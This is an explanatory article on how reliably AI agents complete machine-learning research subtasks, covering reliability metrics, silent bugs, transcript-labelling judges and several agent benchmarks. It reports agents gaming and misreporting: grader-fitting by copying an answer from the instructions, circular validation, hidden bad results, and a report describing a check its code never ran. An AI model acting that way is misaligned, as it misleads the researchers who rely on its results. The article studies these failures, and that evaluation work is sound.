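# Which machine-learning research subtasks AI agents complete reliably and which they fail

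## The steps of a machine-learning experiment and what counts as reliable

Machine-learning research is mostly experimental. A researcher has an idea for training a model better, writes and runs a program to test it, compares the result with that of an existing method and decides whether the idea helped. AI agents can now attempt all of these steps on their own. An agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, files, memory and control loop. Two common harnesses are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Any test of an agent tests the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The transcript is the complete record of a run, including the agent's messages, its commands, their outputs and the files it made.

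AI agents are much better at some parts of research than others, so it helps to divide a project into steps first.

### One project and its subtasks

Suppose an agent has to find out whether a new learning-rate schedule improves a small language model. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights, and the schedule sets how that rate changes during training. The agent has to train the model with the new schedule and with the usual one, which serves as the baseline for comparison. It then compares the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) on passages the model has not seen. The loss also depends on chance, because the weights start at random values and the data arrive in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so the agent can repeat each run with several seeds to see how much the loss varies by chance alone.

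The project breaks into nine subtasks, and they differ in what the agent gets back for its efforts.

| Subtask | Feedback | How soon | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the environment (libraries, data, GPU) | Installation messages; an import that works or fails | Seconds to minutes | The wrong version of a library may load normally and compute something slightly different |
| Write the code | Little until the code runs, apart from tests the agent writes | Seconds, with a short trial run | The agent's tests can share its misunderstanding |
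| Run it | Log lines, the loss, GPU use | Minutes to hours | A stalled job can keep the GPU busy |
| Fix errors | An error message and a line number | Seconds to minutes | The fault may lie far from the line where the program stopped |
| Tune (peak rate, warm-up length, batch size) | A score after every trial | Minutes to hours | The best of many trials is partly luck; extra tuning of the new schedule alone favours it |
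| Notice that something is wrong | None, unless the agent goes looking | Possibly never | A broken run can have a normal-looking loss curve |
| Judge the result | Two sets of numbers | When all seeds finish | A gap smaller than the spread between seeds looks like a gain |
| Change course | A run of poor results, with no signal to stop | Hours or days | Each small gain looks like a reason to continue |
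| Report | None during the run; perhaps a reader's objection | Days, weeks or never | A fluent report reads the same whether or not the logs support it |

Agents get less feedback on the steps further down the table. An agent loses a few seconds to a failed import and can try again. It gets no such signal about whether a difference of 0.01 in loss is real, or whether an idea deserves another day of work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, noted that agents struggled in environments without clear feedback loops.

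Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, often remove the step in the top row by supplying a ready-made environment. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes execution look solved, because crashes and broken shell commands are concentrated in the setup that the benchmark has already done. Supplying the environment can still be reasonable. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents the code of five recent papers with each paper's own method removed, and supplied working environments so that a missing library would not be mistaken for a lack of research ability.

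An agent has to interpret even the feedback from a running job. In one ResearchGym run, a Claude Code agent's training job crashed and its log file stopped growing at 12:57. The agent checked the file at least six times between 20:46 and 22:13 that evening. It noted that the timestamp was stuck, guessed that the output might be buffered, and kept waiting.

### Visible errors and silent failures

A visible error stops the program or prints a message. A silent failure lets the program finish and report a plausible but wrong result.

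In the learning-rate project, an error can stop the program or let it finish with a misleading result. If the agent feeds the model a batch of the wrong shape, the program halts and prints the two shapes that do not match. If the code updates the learning rate once per pass through the data when it should do so at every step, the program runs to the end and the loss falls, as it does in most training runs. But the new schedule never ran as designed, so the agent is comparing the baseline with the wrong schedule.

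Software engineers knew about this problem before AI agents existed. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), a study of the libraries Keras and TensorFlow, defined silent bugs as those that cause wrong computation without a crash, a hang or an error message. One was a fault in saving and reloading a model that had reached 100% accuracy in training. Silent bugs can also be present in a library before the agent writes any code. *TTrace* (2025), a checking tool for large-scale training, detected eleven known silent bugs in two NVIDIA libraries and three new ones, which NVIDIA confirmed. In some of these bugs, an operation received wrongly scaled input.

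Crash bugs and silent bugs require different detection methods. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) lists the standard methods for crash bugs, which are error messages for exceptions, timeouts for hangs, and special tools for memory faults. Detecting a silent bug requires something to compare the output with, such as a separate numerical estimate of a gradient. In the learning-rate project, the agent could print the rate at every step and compare it with the intended curve, but it would have to think of doing this.

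In one example from ResearchGym, an agent was asked to improve a reinforcement-learning method and given a hint to train a generative model that produces extra experience for the learner. The agent's plan described the idea correctly, but the store for the generated experience was empty at every checkpoint, and the logs recorded its size as zero each time. The run had other faults too, and it ended with an average return of 71, compared with 4,101 for the published method.

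Silent faults are harder for agents to catch than explicit errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that planted faults in agents' tools. The agents flagged an explicit error in 91% of trials and a plausible wrong value in 59%. The trials were not machine-learning experiments, so the exact figures may not apply to those.

### What reliable means

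An agent does a subtask reliably if it succeeds on nearly every attempt under the same conditions, so a single success shows only that it can do the subtask.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use "reliability" more broadly, to cover consistency across repeated runs, robustness to small changes in the conditions, predictability of failure and limits on the harm that failures do. They measure the consistency of outcomes by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. For a single task, this value is 0 at p = 0.5 and 1 at either p = 1 or p = 0, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so research also needs a high p. Predictability matters because a researcher can plan around an agent that fails in known places. Accuracy alone does not distinguish that agent from one that fails equally often at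 random.

Three measures recur in the literature. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The third, usually written pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds with probability p = 0.7 on each of k = 5 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%, and the chance of five successes is 0.7⁵, or 17%. The same agent can therefore look nearly perfect or rather poor, depending on which figure a paper reports.

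Which number matters depends on whether the good attempt can be identified. If the agent tunes a model five times and a reliable validation score ranks the results, one good attempt may be enough. But if it judges five times whether a difference is real and is right only once, the correct judgement is useless without an outside check to identify it. Pass@k is therefore nearly irrelevant for the lower rows of the table.

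In practice p is unknown, so researchers estimate these measures from a limited number of recorded attempts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives the usual method, which is to take every possible group of k recorded attempts and calculate the share with at least one success for pass@k, or with only successes for pass^k. If an agent succeeds in seven of ten attempts, every group of five contains a success because only three attempts failed, so the estimate of pass@5 is 100%. Only 21 of the 252 groups consist entirely of successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 8.3%, about half the 17% that p = 0.7 implies. The method is right on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate from ten attempts can be far off. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) stresses that repeated failures don't prove inability either.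 An agent with a 30% chance of success on each attempt fails five times in a row in 17% of cases.

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair. With the model Devstral-2 and a minimal harness, pass@1 was 63.5%, pass@5 was 76.2% and pass^5 was 49.1%. If every task had the same 63.5% chance of success, the formulas would give a pass@5 of 99.4% and a pass^5 of about 10%. The measured values are much closer together because the agent solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a similar result from METR's data, where repeated runs all agreed on 83% of tasks, compared with roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. An agent with a mediocre average can therefore still do some work dependably, which is a good reason to assess subtasks separately.

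Current models still often succeed at a task once but not every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave each model twenty attempts at 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of them, but its estimated rate of succeeding all twenty times was 17.60%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts, with 58.31%, but second on succeeding all twenty times, with 46.89%. On coding tasks, *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that scores fell by a factor of two to three when models had to succeed in all three attempts rather than at least one. Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 and found only small gains in overall reliability, though they tested general-assistant and customer-service tasks rather than research.

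### What happens over many steps

A project needs a sequence of steps to go right. If it has ten independent steps and each succeeds with probability 0.95, all ten succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Raising that to 90% would require a success rate of about 99% per step. Wang and colleagues give a longer example, in which each step succeeds 99% of the time and the chance of a faultless run drops below one half at step 69.

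Real steps are not independent, so the actual success rate can be higher or lower than 60%. It can be higher because agents can repair mistakes. Suppose the agent noticed every failure in the ten-step project and could retry each failed step once, with the same 95% chance of success. Each step would then succeed 99.75% of the time, and the whole project would succeed 97.5% of the time instead of 60%.

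A mistake in one step can spoil the steps that follow. If the data loader in the learning-rate project is faulty, the agent tunes on, judges and reports wrong numbers, even if it does each step competently. Wang and colleagues cite figures for an early agent built on GPT-4, whose file edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of that drop may be because failed edits happen on harder tasks, a caution they raise about such comparisons.

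They also use a small model of the process. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, while a run with an error has a 5% chance of becoming irrecoverable and a chance r of returning to a clean state. After 100 steps, about 5% of runs are clean if r = 0, and about 60% if r = 0.25. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why silent failures do so much damage, because an agent seldom recovers from an error it has not noticed.

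Steps within one project also share that project's difficulty. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent's risk of failure is constant for every minute the task would take a human, so its success rate falls exponentially with task length. The task length at which an agent succeeds half the time would then be about 3.1 times the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. METR measured a ratio of four to six, and Ord has since concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao disputes the inference, because a curve of success against task length mixes easy tasks with hard ones. Successes on long tasks come disproportionately from the easy ones, so the curve flattens even if the risk within each task never changes. Separating the two explanations requires repeated runs of the same task, ideally at several lengths.

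### Why one final score cannot locate the failure

Most benchmarks score the end of this chain with a single number. In ResearchGym, an agent built on GPT-5, a model from August 2025, beat the strongest baseline in 1 of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the benchmark's graded parts on average. About 85% of its commands ran without an error. Bad code, bad ideas or bad use of time could explain the low final score, and the command success rate rules out only the simplest coding problem, that most commands failed to run.

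An average score can mislead readers about why an agent failed, as a case from Fei and colleagues shows. The agent had to recover hidden parameters of physical equations in six test problems, and the benchmark averaged its improvement over a reference solution. The agent beat the reference on four problems, but its average was −1.96 because it scored −12.1 on one. It failed at deciding what to do next, although the average alone would suggest weak modelling throughout. The agent had noted that the problem with the −12.1 score dominated the result, but it made only one unsuccessful attempt to improve it. It then spent its remaining effort on a problem where it already beat the reference, raising that score from +0.38 to +0.79.

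An agent can also score well while failing the task. In another of their cases, the agent was supposed to learn a solution from training data. Instead, it found the exact answer in the task's instructions and submitted it without reading the data, achieving an error near zero. This is called grader-fitting, which means raising the score without doing the work it is meant to measure.

*FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, sorts the causes of a missed finding by stage. An agent may have changed the method, corrupted the data through a bug, run too few samples, or done the experiment properly and misread the result. All of these lower the score in the same way. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents debugged their code and managed their GPUs without help but did not produce papers of top-conference quality. They struggled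 to find new approaches once their experiments had falsified their first hypotheses. These findings came from the logs of the runs, and most of what is known about how agents perform on individual subtasks also comes from reading transcripts.

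## How transcripts are read to find where a run failed

The log of a single research run can exceed four million characters, not counting the agent's code and data files. To find where runs fail, researchers either read a few transcripts closely or have a language model label many. Fei and colleagues combined these methods for AutoResearchEval, a collection of 800 research runs released in August 2026. Experts first read runs to identify the kinds of failure that occur, and a judging agent then looked for those failures in all 800.

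### The tasks and the runs

To make the tasks, Fei and colleagues started from 5,878 published papers and used a language model to split papers into parts. They showed the agents only the established view of the subject and the gap or contradiction that the paper set out to resolve, and hid its claims and conclusion. After dropping papers that needed laboratory work, private data or just a single lookup, they ended with 100 tasks in seven fields, from medicine to geophysics.

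Seventy tasks are open-ended, so the agent has no score to measure its progress. In one, the agent has to work out whether volcanic ash can bury enough soil carbon to offset the carbon dioxide from an eruption. The other 30 have a measurable target, and many of them amount to training a model, for instance to outline brain tumours in scans.

Eight agents attempted each task once, with about four hours per attempt. Six ran in Claude Code on different models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The other two were GPT-5 mini in Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google's Gemini CLI. Runs averaged 92 steps. In each run, the agent was supposed to go from a hypothesis to a written paper, then review the paper as a sceptical referee would.

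### Forty-five patterns on two axes

The experts read complete runs, including code and data files, without a checklist. They wrote down each failure they saw, grouped similar ones and continued until they found nothing new. They identified 45 failure patterns, each with a stage and a root cause.

The stage is where in the project the failure appears: planning, retrieval, execution, analysis, writing or self-review. Eight patterns belong to no single stage, such as an early slip that spoils everything after it. The root cause is one of four explanations:

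- Grounding: the agent's claims don't match its code, data or sources.
- Depth: the agent searches too little, criticises its own work weakly or never revises its plan.
- Integrity: the agent takes a shortcut, such as a test that cannot fail, or hides bad results.
- Engineering: the program crashes, numbers overflow or an output file is missing or corrupt.

A single stage can go wrong for any of these reasons. During execution, an agent might crash its program (engineering), write working code for a method other than the one it describes (grounding), keep adjusting small settings when it needs a new approach (depth), or test a model on data that the model generated (integrity). Better debugging would help with the first of these failures but not the other three.

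Some failures are visible only in the code. In one run, an agent compared LightGBM, a forecasting model that combines many small decision trees, with a neural network. LightGBM had an average error of 6% and the neural network 49%, so the agent concluded that deep networks were unnecessary. But its code, as noted in a comment, gave only LightGBM the past values of the quantity being forecast. The agent had found in its own analysis that the value one hour earlier was the strongest predictor. Fei and colleagues classify this as an analysis-stage failure with depth as the root cause, because the agent never made a fair comparison with the baseline.

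### A judge that opens the files

The judge is also an agent, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code. It starts a fresh session for each run and receives the task, the full log, the agent's final files and, where they exist, the scoring program and the hidden answers. It can search the log and repeat calculations that need little compute. It then writes an analysis of every stage and must support each issue with a line number, a file name, a code identifier or an exact value. It is instructed not to blame the final result on a draft the agent discarded, and not to give credit for naming a flaw that the agent then left in place.

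In a second pass, a language model matches each issue to one of the 45 patterns, or to none. A pattern counts as a hit if the analysis describes the failure as established, and as partial if the analysis mentions it only with qualifications. Each pattern counts at most once per run, even if the agent repeats the mistake.

Three experts labelled 50 of the runs by hand so that Fei and colleagues could check the judge. The percentage of labels on which the judge and the experts agree overstates the judge's accuracy. Most patterns are absent from most runs, so a judge that labelled every pattern "absent" would usually be right.

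### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. Let p_o be the share of labels on which two raters agree, and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

For 278 cases in *ShellBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday tasks, a language model and human annotators separately judged whether the agent's work met a criterion.

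| | Humans: pass | Humans: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model: pass | 186 | 12 |
| Model: fail | 16 | 64 |

The model and the humans agreed on 250 cases, or 89.9%. The model passed 71.2% of the cases and the humans passed 72.7%. By chance, both would pass 0.712 × 0.727 = 51.8% of cases and both would fail 0.288 × 0.273 = 7.9%, for a total chance agreement of about 59.6%. Kappa is therefore (0.899 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596), or 0.75.

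For comparison with their judging agent, Fei and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5 read each log in a single call, without the files. This single-call judge agreed with the experts on 84.6% of the pattern labels, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.53. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 67%, the rate two raters would reach if each marked a random 21% of the patterns as present (0.21² + 0.79² ≈ 0.67). The judging agent, which opened the files, agreed with the experts on 92.1% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.75.

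The single-call judge, which read only the text of the log, found most of the failures that the experts had found but missed 36.5% of them, compared with 19.3% for the judge with the files. It also raised more false alarms: the experts had not marked 29.8% of the failures it reported, compared with 14.6% for the judge with the files. Fei and colleagues credit the improvement to the files, but the better judge also had structured instructions, search tools and up to 90 turns, so their comparison can't show how much the files contributed by themselves.

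The missing evidence probably matters a lot, judging by two other studies. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026), three language models sorted 150 failed runs into seven failure modes, but the records they saw left out the flags that define two of the modes. None of the models chose either mode for any run, although the original rule-based labels assigned 45 of the 150 runs to those two. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah had a language model look for four kinds of methodological fault in AI-generated research. The model did about as well as chance when it saw only the finished paper, and much better when it also had the logs and code.

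AutoResearchEval contains an example of the same problem. One agent's report described a cross-check of 44 items from historical texts, but its code never ran the check. An automatic scorer that did not compare the report with the code gave the run full marks.

### What the 12,712 failures count

The judging agent recorded 12,712 hits in the 800 runs, or about 16 of the 45 patterns per run. Adding up the published counts for each pattern gives this distribution:

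| Root cause | Patterns | Hits | Share of hits | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 13 | 4,256 | 33.5% | 1,029 |
| Grounding | 12 | 3,944 | 31.0% | 846 |
| Depth | 13 | 3,510 | 27.6% | 1,781 |
| Engineering | 7 | 1,002 | 7.9% | 856 |

Engineering's share is low partly because it has fewer patterns than the other causes. It also has fewer hits per pattern, averaging 143 compared with 308 for the rest. Including partial cases raises its share to 10.8%.

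The analysis stage has the most hits, at 21%, and execution has 14%. Nearly two-thirds of the execution hits are either code that departs from the described method or validation that relies on a circular test or a shortcut. Both problems can occur in a program that runs without an error, so even at the execution stage most of the recorded failures are not coding breakdowns.

The 7.9% is engineering's share of all hits, which doesn't measure how often agents fail at engineering. An agent that made one engineering error and twelve other errors in every run would have an engineering share of only 7.7%, even though it failed at engineering every time. In AutoResearchEval, runs averaged 1.25 engineering hits. The judge established execution faults, which include unhandled errors, numerical overflow and unseeded randomness, in 25.8% of runs and raised them with qualifications in another 25%. The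 rate of established execution faults ranged from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 44% for Qwen3.7-Max.

Even these rates are closer to a record of the faults that survived to the end of a run than to failure rates for each subtask. An agent that stops after planning cannot fail at analysis, and an agent that crashes its program five times and repairs it each time may get no hit at all, because the judge looks mainly at what the agent delivered. Each agent also tried each task only once, so the counts don't show whether it gets a step wrong every time or only half the time.

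The total also depends on how many issues the judge is required to report. An automatic checker normally rejects any analysis with fewer than 28 issues and requires the next attempt to list at least five more. The minimum is lower for runs that offer little to analyse. The judge must give evidence for each issue, which limits invention, but the quota probably leads it to report small faults that a human reader would pass over. The quota may also make strong and weak agents look more alike than they are. Opus 4.8 had the fewest hits, about 14 per run, and Qwen3.7-Max had the most, about 18.

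The validation gives another reason to be wary of the figure of 16. If its accuracy, precision and recall were calculated over all the labels pooled together, they imply that the experts marked about 11 patterns per run and the judge about 10. Either those 50 runs had unusually few failures, or the validation and the figure of 16 used different standards for counting a hit.

### How far the labels can be trusted

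The first concern for machine-learning research is that many of the open-ended tasks come from laboratory or field sciences. An agent without suitable measurements often built a simulation and tested its idea on that. This probably inflates the integrity count, in which 69% of runs had circular validation or similar shortcuts. An agent that compares learning-rate schedules can train on real text and test on held-out passages, so it has less reason to use circular validation. But code that departs from the described method seems just as possible there as in a simulation of a cell.

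The judge would also probably agree less with the experts on new runs than it did in the validation. The experts revised their definitions over five rounds of labelling the same 50 runs, until their agreement with each other reached a kappa of 0.85. Fei and colleagues then tested the judge on the runs that had shaped the definitions.

A single kappa for all 45 patterns can hide some that are labelled very unreliably. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of groups of agents, compared an automated judge with the majority vote of four experts and found kappas from 0.51 to 0.73 for its four labels. In *BenchTrace* (2026), the kappa between two language models labelling the type of failure ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 across six environments, with low values where the set of types was more complicated. Human labels can also be inconsistent. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) derived its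 failure modes from agent runs in a similar way, and agreement between two rounds of human labels was only 0.66, which the project treats as a ceiling for its automated judge.

Fei and colleagues give no separate agreement figures for their patterns or root causes, but they treat the depth labels as less certain than the others. This is sensible, because the files can show whether the code matches the report, but deciding whether an agent considered enough hypotheses takes judgement. The judge recorded 184 hits and 309 partial cases for the pattern of getting stuck in a narrow set of hypotheses, compared with 552 hits and 16 partial cases for circular validation.

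The root cause of a failure is harder to establish than the stage where it occurred, because a transcript contains what the agent did and wrote but not why. In the forecasting run, the comment in the code suggests that the agent knew it was giving the two models different inputs, so one could reasonably call that an integrity failure rather than a lack of depth.

Fei and colleagues attribute the failures to the models rather than the harnesses because the same patterns recur in all eight agents. But they didn't run any model in more than one harness. The eight agents also had the same tasks, similar instructions and the same judge, any of which could make their failures look alike.

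Sometimes a run fails because the task or its scoring is faulty. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, used language models to look for errors in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's creators confirmed 12 defects. One task told the agent to use one data file while the reference solution used another. A second asked for molecules in SMILES, a notation that writes chemical structures as text, but the scoring script looked for drug names. An agent that followed either instruction could lose marks, and someone who read only the transcript would look for a mistake the agent never made. The AutoResearchEval judge has some protection against this because it can read the scoring program. It also allows for the possibility that a score of zero has nothing to do with the research, as in one run where the scoring service was down.

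### Reading a few runs or labelling many

Close reading is better for following a decision through a long project. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* uses it on five runs, with experts on each research question as reviewers. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra describe four attempts at machine-learning research, three of which failed, and list six recurring failure modes. Both papers deal directly with machine learning, unlike most AutoResearchEval tasks.

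But a few runs give little evidence of how common a failure is. If runs are independent, a failure that affects 10% of them has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of not appearing in any of five. A failure that appears in all five is probably common, though its true rate could still be not much above one half. Close readers can also disagree about what caused a failure. The five-run study's coauthors differ on whether its failures come from a lack of creativity, poor judgement or fixation on an early idea.

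Automated labelling has the opposite weakness. With 800 independent runs, chance alone would move a rate of 25.8% by only about three percentage points either way, but the judge's error rate on that pattern is unknown. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* uses its automatic labels to compare overall distributions and avoids drawing conclusions from individual runs. AutoResearchEval's counts should be read the same way. The gap between 577 runs with code that departs from the described method and 51 with a misdiagnosed infrastructure error is too large for judge error to explain, but a difference of 419 to 415 hits doesn't show which of two patterns is more common.

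Both methods give the same result on engineering, which makes that result more convincing. Opus 4.8 had the fewest execution faults of the eight agents in AutoResearchEval, and it also coped with the engineering in the five-run study, where it had a different harness and days to work.

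## Writing experiment code, running it and fixing visible errors

Agents are better at engineering than at other parts of research, mainly because they get quick feedback when a program breaks. An agent writes code, runs it, reads the error message, edits the code and runs it again. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents did all the engineering this way in six-day runs. The method works less well when the code runs but does the wrong thing, or when an error only appears after the agent has finished.

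### The edit-and-run loop

Suppose an agent writes a small network that sorts 32 × 32-pixel images into ten classes, and trains it on batches of 64 images. The first layer turns each image into 16 feature maps of the same size. A pooling step halves the height and width of each map, and the last layer converts the result into ten class scores. On the first run, the program stops and PyTorch prints an error message saying that a 64 × 4096 matrix cannot be multiplied by a 1024 × 10 matrix.

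The agent can work out most of the problem from those four numbers. The first matrix has 64 rows, one per image, so it holds the data. Each image has 4,096 values, or 16 maps of 16 × 16, which is the output size after one pooling step. The last layer takes 1,024 values, or 16 maps of 8 × 8, which would be the size after two. So the agent has either left out a pooling step or given the last layer the wrong size. PyTorch also lists the function calls that led to the failure, so the agent knows which file and line to open.

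Adding the pooling step and enlarging the last layer would each remove the error, but they produce different networks, and the error message doesn't show which one the task called for. If the specification has two pooling steps and the agent enlarges the layer instead, the code will run with no visible error but build the wrong network.

An agent's fix for an out-of-memory error can also change the experiment's result. The error message gives the amount of memory the program requested and the amount that was free, and the agent can usually get the program running by halving the batch from 64 images to 32. But the model then updates its weights twice as often, using half as many images each time. A more careful agent would add up the gradients from two batches of 32 before each update, which keeps the effective batch at 64 for most models.

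An agent can also get stuck because it never printed the information it needed. *MLToolBench* (2026) started from failed runs, identified what information the agent had lacked and supplied a tool to get it. Its 67 tools include checks on tensor shapes, configuration files and output formats. A tool was kept only if the agent got past the original failure when given the tool. Agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt by luck, so this doesn't prove that every tool helped, but it suggests that some coding failures happen because the agent didn't check something rather than because it didn't know what to do.

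### Fixing a reported bug

Agents can write, run and fix code most easily when someone has already reported a bug. Building a training pipeline from a specification is harder because the agent has more to decide, and implementing a method from a paper is harder still because papers leave out many details.

*ML-Dev-Bench* (Padigela, Shah and Juyal, 2025) tested five agents on 30 tasks and scored different types of development work separately. The best agent used OpenHands, an open-source coding harness, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024).

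| Type of task | Example | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset handling | Download a dataset and load only its noisy labels | 3 of 3 |
| Connecting a tool | Log a run to an experiment tracker | 1 of 1 |
| Model training | Fine-tune an image classifier | 5 of 6 |
| Debugging | Repair mismatched tensor shapes | 4 of 7 |
| Model implementation | Add a new kind of attention layer | 2 of 7 |
| Model performance | Improve on a baseline's accuracy | 0 of 6 |

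The agent fixed two shape mismatches, a loss that had turned into NaN (the value a computer returns for an undefined number) and the wrong normalisation for a pretrained model. One of the three bugs it failed to fix involved problems in both the model and the data loader. Four of the five agents repaired a shape mismatch in a model's forward pass, more than repaired any other bug. Two of those four used GPT-4o and completed only five of the 30 tasks, so even weak agents could use a clear error message.

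The samples are small, with one reported result per task. An agent with a 40% chance of success on each dataset task would complete all three 6% of the time. The order of the middle rows is also uncertain. Debugging scored lower than training here, even though the agent had less to write.

Current models do much better on well-specified repairs. OpenAI has used Monorepo-Bench to test its models on these. An agent receives a written description of a change to a large internal codebase, and hidden tests check its edits. OpenAI dropped the benchmark from its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) because it was becoming saturated, meaning it no longer separated new models well.

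Bugs from real experiments are harder for agents to fix. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a median score of 50.5% on an evaluation based on 41 bugs that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-5.5 was at most slightly better than its predecessor, and it was less reliable on the bugs that would have taken a person longest. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the July release, did better but still solved only some of the difficult cases.

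### Building to a specification

In ML-Dev-Bench's training tasks, the agent had to load a pretrained model, write or adapt the training code and produce the required files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed five of the six tasks in OpenHands and four in a simpler harness. In the simpler harness, it sometimes handed back control while training was still running and said the model should reach the required performance. It also set up a dataset correctly when that was the whole task, but failed to do so as part of a longer training pipeline.

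More recently, *MLOps-Bench* (Tran, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could make specified changes to real machine-learning repositories. An agent might have to make a data loader reject invalid records, or save a description of each trained model along with its weights. The agent sees the request and the repository, then edits the code. Hidden tests then check that the new behaviour works and that the old behaviour still does.

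The best agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, completed 31.2% of tasks and passed 68.7% of individual tests. An agent that changed nothing should pass about 57% of the tests, because 736 of the 1,299 in the evaluation set check behaviour that should already work. The 68.7% is therefore a weaker sign of substantial partial progress than Tran and colleagues take it to be. The other five agents fell below the 57% baseline, passing between 31% and 53% of tests, probably because a single broken import can stop every test in a file.

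This table shows the share of each agent's failed tasks that Tran and colleagues attributed to each cause, which is more informative than the totals.

| Cause of failure | Codex, GPT-5.5 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code does the wrong thing | 56.8% | 37.3% | 42.0% |
| Import missing or broken | 20.5% | 34.7% | 20.0% |
| Library not installed | 13.6% | 20.0% | 14.0% |
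| File missing | 4.5% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| Syntax error | 3.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Configuration or data unreadable | 1.1% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Test ran out of time | 0.0% | 1.3% | 14.0% |

Agents very rarely write code that Python cannot parse. Semantic errors caused about 17 times as many of Codex's failures as syntax errors did. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of automated research, likewise identifies the main difficulty as writing code that is semantically correct rather than just plausible.

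But the visible errors in the middle rows (broken imports, missing libraries, missing files, syntax errors and unreadable configurations) together account for 43% of Codex's failures and 60% of those of Claude Code with Sonnet. Running the affected code in the test environment would have produced an error message immediately. Both harnesses let the agent run commands, so it is surprising that these errors remained.

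Most likely, the agent never ran that part of the code, or ran it under different conditions from the tests. Tran and colleagues attribute many of these failures to wrong module paths and to libraries that the agent had newly added or assumed were available. Some failures could also come from hidden tests that expected a function to have a particular name. Agents are good at fixing the errors they trigger, but they still have to decide what to run before submitting their work.

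The same study gives some evidence of how much it helps agents to run and repair their code. GPT-5.5 completed 31.2% of tasks in Codex but 16.9% in a simpler harness. The gap was much smaller for Sonnet 4.6, which completed 16.5% in Claude Code and 14.5% in the simpler harness. The paper's error analysis describes the simpler harness as unable to run tests or repair its code, but an earlier definition gives it code execution, so it isn't entirely clear how the harnesses differ.

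These comparisons need some caution because the agents may not have been scored on the same tasks. The evaluation set has 187 tasks, but no whole number of successes out of 187 gives 31.2%. The published percentages fit 40 successes in 128 tasks for Codex and 12 in 62 for Claude Code with Opus. A difference in tasks would affect the ranking of the agents more than the mix of failures within each one.

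GPT-5.5 also did surprisingly poorly here, given that OpenAI's similar internal test, Monorepo-Bench, was close to saturation. People wrote the prompts, tests and hints for Monorepo-Bench, while Tran and colleagues used a language model to generate their tasks and tests from the repositories. The generated requests may be harder to interpret, or the generated tests may be stricter about details. Scores on Monorepo-Bench may also have levelled off well below 100%. Whatever the reason, a high score on specified changes in one company's codebase doesn't guarantee similar reliability in an unfamiliar repository.

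### Implementing a method from a paper

A paper is a much looser specification. ML-Dev-Bench included a few tasks based on papers, and the best agent succeeded on two, both versions of one task involving ChannelViT, an image model. It failed to implement multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving design for language models, and proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning method.

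Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, studied this job in much more detail. They gave agents 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference, ICML 2024, and asked them to reproduce the experiments from scratch without looking at the original code. With the help of one author of each paper, they broke the work into 8,316 requirements that a submission either meets or doesn't. Each requirement is one of three types:

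- Code development: the source code appears to contain a correct implementation of some part of the method.
- Execution: a particular experiment ran.
- Result match: the output agrees with a particular finding in the paper.

One of the papers is about predicting which examples a language model will forget when it learns new ones. To meet one code requirement for that paper, the agent must write code that builds the training and test sets. An execution requirement is met if the agent's code evaluated the method without one of its terms, for every model and dataset. The matching result requirement is met if removing the term lowered the average score, as the paper reports.

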